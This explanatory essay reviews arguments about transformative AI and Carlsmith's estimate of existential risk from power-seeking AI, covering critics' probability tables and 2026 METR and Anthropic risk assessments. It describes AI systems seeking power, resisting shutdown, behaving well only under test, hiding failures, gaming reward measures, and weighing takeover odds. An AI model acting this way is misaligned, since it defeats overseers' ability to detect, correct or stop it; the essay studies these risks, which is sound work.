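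Shah said he especially liked the argument that 2% growth can't last, because it doesn't rely on controversial claims about AI. He had been uneasy about how "grand" such claims tend to be, but now felt significantly more comfortable with them. He was still somewhat uneasy because, if civilisation could last for billions of years, it is surprising to find ourselves at the very start. Somebody might conclude that we live in a simulation, or that something almost certainly drives civilisations like ours extinct, and in either case working on AI risk might achieve nothing extraordinary. A reader answered that even people in a simulation might affect something important. Shah agreed, but said they could also be in a simulation where they affect nothing important.

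The most thorough criticism came from a researcher who had read drafts of the series at the Future of Humanity Institute and later wrote about it on the EA Forum. He complained that Karnofsky never gives a measure of importance for comparing centuries. He also pointed out that Karnofsky lists ways our time is special without showing how much each raises the chance of transformative AI. He thought the vivid details about digital people and galaxies make the story more persuasive, even though each added detail makes it less probable. And Karnofsky wrote that he would still think the general idea "importantly right" if the claim in the title were false, which makes the claim hard to test.

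This is a good objection to the title and to the last row of the table. It is weaker against the forecast that transformative AI will probably arrive this century, which doesn't depend on comparing centuries. Another reader had urged Karnofsky to focus on that forecast, since AI could be as big as the Industrial Revolution and still be followed by equally big revolutions. Karnofsky agreed that the claims were different but kept his title because he thought a milder one wouldn't convey how much was at stake.

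In a separate dispute about the growth record, one commenter noted that the economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to about 3%. Earlier in history, three doublings had normally brought faster growth. Karnofsky accepted that this mattered. He said that economic trends alone would lead him to put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5 to 10%, and that his higher figure came from the analysis of AI. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends mostly on AI forecasts like Cotra's.

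### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Researchers can now partly measure whether AI is speeding up its own development. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks to interview about 15 employees and study internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

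According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main calculation from benchmark scores showed Anthropic's models improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, though other choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

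This looks like an early version of Karnofsky's feedback loop, with people still doing essential work in it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so current AI isn't PASTA. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

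Other measurements are weaker. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled what its researchers get done, if the code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR (2026) had also tried to measure the speed-up by having software developers do some tasks without AI, but so many refused that it considered the data unreliable.

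Much of METR's evidence from Anthropic involves tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out, so it may not carry over to more complex work. PASTA would also have to develop things like new drugs and engines, which need physical tests, one of the sources of delay Davidson had worried about.

The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, about a tenth of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. He expected no such growth within a couple of decades of his report, so this is little evidence against it later in the century. Karnofsky's 10% estimate for 2036 now looks low, given how much research AI already does and that nearly ten years remain.

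Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in its progress. In 2021 he told readers not to rush to "do something", because it was hard to know which actions would help. By the time of a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he had a list of 39 projects he wanted people to take on. He said people with almost any skills could now help "maybe humanity's most important event ever" go better.

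## Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

Karnofsky left open whether transformative AI would turn out well or badly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), Carlsmith put the probability of one bad outcome, an existential catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, at about 5% by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He made a draft public in April 2021, and Shah summarised it on 8 December in issue 170 of the Alignment Newsletter.

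### Which systems, and why they might seek power

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties:

- **Advanced capabilities:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** their model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow if they gained or kept power over people.

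He calls these APS systems, short for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo makes plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only a Go board.

Carlsmith calls a system misaligned if it does something its designers didn't intend because of a problem with its objectives. A trading program that loses money by misjudging a share price is only incompetent. His example of misalignment is an AI that should supply electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, sends it to only one. That could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be much more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted when people tried to take the grid away from it. A system is "PS-misaligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it would do such things in some physically possible situation, and "practically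 PS-misaligned" if it will actually meet such a situation.

Carlsmith expects misaligned APS systems to seek power by default because power helps with almost any objective. For example, OpenAI trained AI players in simulated hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but the players also learned to grab and lock the movable blocks and ramps. People are a possible counterexample, since most don't try to take over anything. Carlsmith replies that for most people, seeking power isn't worth the effort. Most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but few will devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company.

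### Why the remedies are hard

It is hard to solve this problem by giving a system the right objectives, because developers train it to score well on some measure, which may differ from what they want. One AI that earned rewards for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure might not produce the right objectives. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system that has learned to find green arrows scores as well as one that has learned to find exits, and they behave differently only when the arrow is somewhere else.

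Developers could try to give AI systems short-term objectives, which leave little time for seizing power to be useful. But people will want AI for long projects such as running a company, and training on long tasks tends to produce long-term objectives.

Limiting an AI's capabilities might also help. An AI that is good at cancer research but bad at hacking and persuasion seems much safer than one good at everything, and about as useful for curing cancer. But general systems adapt better to new tasks and may be cheaper to develop, and a system that specializes in designing viruses is dangerous anyway. Developers would also have to stop a system from picking up dangerous skills while it learns useful ones on the job. And any method that relies on systems being weak stops working when someone builds stronger ones.

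Carlsmith compares controlling a system's circumstances to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. You pay Bob for his work, you don't give him access to the company's bank account, and the law deters him from stealing. This works less well if Bob is a brilliant hacker nobody can catch.

Tests before release should catch many problems, but a strategically aware system has a reason to behave well in them. Something similar has happened with very simple programs. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms reproduced, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted. When he randomised the test, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

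Some developers may release a system they have doubts about, because it is useful or because a competitor would otherwise release one first. People would then have to correct it. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", early failures that alert everyone to the problem, and he thinks people may well contain them. But penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems will also make fewer visible mistakes, so a lack of failures could mean that the problem is solved or that the systems hide it better. Warnings also may not be enough, as governments have had decades of them about climate change without solving it.

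### The six premises

Carlsmith turned this into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Hard alignment: safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power if deployed but look attractive anyway | 40% | 21% |
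| Serious failure: some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise. He also warned that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that using low or high values throughout gave anything from about 1% to 40%.

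Raising only the feasibility premise, from 65% to 95%, brings the total to 7.5%, and raising it to 100% brings the total to 7.9%. Raising either the hard alignment or the disempowerment premise to 100% instead would bring it to 12.8%. Most of the room for disagreement is therefore in those two premises, which better forecasts of when AI will arrive can't settle.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying, without explanation, that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He had earlier told one reviewer that he was thinking of revising the disempowerment premise, because AI is more likely to take over completely in a world where it does a trillion dollars of damage. The probability of that premise would have to rise from 40% to 78% to bring the total to 10% by itself, so he may have changed other premises as well.

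Shah put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided he had set the probability of serious failure too low and moved to about 4%. He differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more optimistic about the remedies, though he called the gap tiny compared with the uncertainty.

### Soares's case for a much higher estimate

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix and got 77%.

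Soares expected powerful AI sooner than Carlsmith did. In 2009, he said, people could still name basic things that AI couldn't do, such as recognising images, but AI had since managed most of them. He also thought things could go wrong even if alignment wasn't extraordinarily hard, as long as it took longer than the time between one team building a dangerous system and somebody deploying one. He imagined developers who catch an AI planning to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans no longer appear, and carry on. Carlsmith replied that such plans would cause much more alarm than that, but that developers might well react this way to less blatant behaviour.

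They also disagreed about warning shots. Soares thought an AI capable of a trillion dollars of damage would probably be capable of killing everyone, so people were unlikely to get a warning on that scale. If they did, he expected them to waste it. COVID-19 had cost about $10 trillion, and governments still hadn't stopped risky experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but noted that countries had reacted strongly to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI killed 50 million people before somebody stopped it, he expected research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building large computing clusters. Soares agreed that this might change minds, but thought such a near miss very unlikely.

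### The case for a much lower estimate

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, put the risk at 0.4%. He thought it plausible that developers could just train systems not to seek power. Most people rarely consider murder as a way to get what they want, perhaps because their upbringing taught them not to, and training might give an AI a similar habit. Carlsmith answered that murder seldom helps people achieve their aims, and that people consider it more often in violent, lawless places where it does help.

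Garfinkel had also argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, people should notice the problem long before it becomes catastrophic, and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing this way. He doubted that human evolution was a good guide to AI training, because developers can work to prevent the wrong objectives, as evolution did not. Soares took evolution as evidence that training often produces the wrong objectives, since it selected people for having children and they invented contraception. Carlsmith largely accepted the point about developers in his replies to Soares.

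The philosopher David Thorstad gave a much lower estimate, about one in five million. He wanted a positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent. His separate paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to mathematical results that people use to argue that AI systems would seek power. Carlsmith mentions one such result but doesn't rely on it, so a flaw in the mathematics wouldn't refute him. Thorstad's request for a better argument is reasonable, since Carlsmith himself names this step as one of those most likely to mislead. But a gap in the argument is only a reason for doubt, and Thorstad's 0.1% probability that alignment is hard requires near certainty that it is easy.

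Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) how likely each premise was. By May 2023 their overall estimate was 1%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three premises and much lower ones to the rest.

| Premise | Soares | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
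|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 85% | 65% | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Incentives | 100% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Hard alignment | 90% | 40% | 58% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Serious failure | 95% | 65% | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 40% | 5% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 100% | 95% | 40% | 75% | 98% |
| Product | 69% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith on disempowerment. They thought that even after power-seeking AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, people would have a 95% chance of keeping or regaining control. Carlsmith said their results had moved him only somewhat, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on questions about the distant future is less proven. He also regarded the catastrophe premise as partly a matter of ethics, and was less inclined to defer to them on that. But that premise makes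 little difference here, since replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their estimates to only 0.5%.

### Does splitting the claim lower the answer?

Soares also worried that Carlsmith's 5% was mostly a result of his method, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain might give every step about 50%. Six steps would then produce 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and three would produce 1 in 8, or 12.5%, whatever the subject.

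Splitting a claim into premises doesn't by itself make it less probable. The chance that A and B are both true is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A. The product comes out too low only if people forget to assume A when they estimate B. For example, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage even though everyone wanted to prevent it, governments are probably responding badly, and disempowerment should look more likely than it does today. One way to check for this error is to compare each person's six-premise product with an estimate they reached in another way. The table includes Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, who expected powerful AI by about 2030.

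| | Product of six premises | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6% (three premises) |
| Soares | 69% | 77% (three premises) |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% (overall) |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% (overall) |

In three of the four comparisons, the estimates differ in the direction Soares predicted. Carlsmith's is the exception, but he had tried to keep his two versions consistent. The other comparisons are also rough. Soares chose his numbers quickly and expected the drop, Kokotajlo's overall figure may include scenarios outside the premises, and the superforecasters' product is calculated from group medians, so it can differ from the median of their individual products.

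The bias is probably real, but it can't account for most of the disagreement. The superforecasters' gap is the largest, at a factor of five. Correcting Carlsmith's figure by that much would give about 26%, a third of Soares's 77%.

Soares suggested breaking survival, rather than catastrophe, into the conditions it requires. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, and the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, then the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but pointed out that people might survive without all three, which makes 22.5% too low. His own 5% estimate is too low for a similar reason, since it leaves out some routes to catastrophe.

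### The premises at the end of 2026

The feasibility and incentives premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021, since companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Setting both to 95% and keeping the other premises fixed gives a total risk of 8.9%. But the other probabilities should change too, because people have less time to solve alignment if the systems in Carlsmith's argument arrive decades before 2070. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if they came later.

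Carlsmith has since changed how he thinks about the later premises. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he argues that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on AI systems being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. A weaker system has to weigh the risk of failure against the benefits of cooperating. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. Trying to take over is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. Carlsmith admits that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting such trade-offs. These trade-offs make power-seeking less likely in systems that people can still stop, but offer little protection against systems that would almost certainly succeed.

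Anthropic now publishes its own assessments of whether its existing models could contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky co-wrote, judged the risk from models deployed by summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed that assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and later reviewed another on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", although it said the evidence could still support "very low".

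In October 2026 METR reviewed the August assessment and agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That judgement covers one company's models as of July 2026, so it can't replace an estimate for all AI systems up to 2070. It is also only weak evidence against the hard-alignment premise, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is low-risk whether or not it is aligned.
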